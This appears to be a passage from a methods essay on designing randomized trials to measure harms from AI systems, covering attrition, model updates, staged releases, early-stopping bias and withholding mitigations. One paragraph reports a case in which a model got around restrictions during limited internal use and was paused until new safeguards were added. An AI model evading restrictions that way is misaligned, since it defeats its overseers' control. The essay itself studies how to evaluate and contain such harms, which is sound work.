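The developer can keep the arms separate for longer and follow up everyone for the same length of time, including people who stop using the system. Longer follow-up adds events, which improves precision, but losing participants offsets some of that gain. Phang and colleagues report that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for the ChatGPT wellbeing trial completed it. If a harm trial lost the same share at random, the standard error would rise by about 60%. The losses probably wouldn't be random, since people who have suffered severe harm may be the least likely to answer a survey.

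The AI systems may also change during a long trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the researchers were designing their study. If an update reaches both arms at the same time, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the mitigation's effect on a changing system. If the update reaches only one arm, the trial measures the combined effect of the update and the mitigation. Using the same model version throughout prevents these problems, but the result may be out of date when the trial ends.

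### Staged releases and early stopping

Developers already release systems in stages, and Paskov and colleagues suggest using these releases as experiments. If a developer randomly chooses who gets the mitigation first, it can compare those users with the ones still waiting. Giving the mitigation first to employees, or to one country, doesn't allow the same comparison.

The drawback is a small mitigation arm. If it contains 5% of two million users, the developer expects only five events there. The fall of 50 events per million is then about two standard errors instead of four. Confidence intervals for mean harm can also have very low coverage when the arms are this unequal.

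Pooling the stages can create a false effect. Suppose a mitigation does nothing, and a million users take part in each of two months. In the first month, 5% have the mitigation and the event rate is 100 per million. In the second, 50% have it and the rate has doubled for unrelated reasons. Pooling both months gives 191 events per million with the mitigation and 134 without it, an apparent increase of 42%. Comparing the arms within each month and then averaging the differences gives the correct estimate of zero.

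A staged release also lets the developer stop when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around restrictions during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and tested them by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI restored limited access. The replayed cases aren't a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate the rate of harm in normal use.

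Stopping after a severe event also biases the estimated rate upward. In Version B, the mitigation causes 0.5 extreme events per million users. If the first one occurs after 100,000 users have had the mitigation and the trial stops there, the observed rate is 10 per million, 20 times the true rate. Suppose the developer always stops at the first such event, or at a million users if there is none. The average estimate is about 7 per million, 14 times the true rate, mainly because the few trials that stop almost immediately give very high estimates.

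The developer shouldn't keep a dangerous system running to get a better estimate. It can decide whether to stop by reviewing the case under a rule written in advance, and the analysis can account for the stopping. One option is to adapt the likelihood-ratio test that Zhu and Duchi studied. If the developer fixes t before the trial instead of choosing the best value afterwards, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 when expected harm is within the chosen limit. The developer can then check the product after every user. Fixing t lowers the test's power, because no single t works well for every pattern of harm.

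### Withholding a mitigation

If the mitigation works as in the main version, a million control users suffer 50 events that it would have prevented. This is hard to justify when good evidence already shows that the mitigation is safe and effective. The case for a trial is stronger when the mitigation could also cause harm, or when the developer can't give it to everyone at once. Control users should keep all existing protections, so that the trial withholds only the new one.

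Phang and colleagues argue that platform users should know about experiments on emotional wellbeing and opt in to them. An ethics board approved their own trial, and participants gave informed consent. Requiring people to opt in makes recruitment harder. At the 12% response rate in *Taming Toxic Talk*, a trial of two million people would need nearly 17 million invitations. The people who agree may also face less risk than those who ignore the invitation. Oversampling high-risk users can recover some precision, but weighting the results can't correct for risks that the developer hasn't measured.

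A developer could limit the harm to control users by giving more high-risk users the mitigation or by ending the control period sooner, but both options leave fewer control events to compare. Skipping the trial can also cause harm. Withholding an effective mitigation from a million people adds an expected 147 severity points, while releasing Version B untested to 100 million people adds about 35,000.
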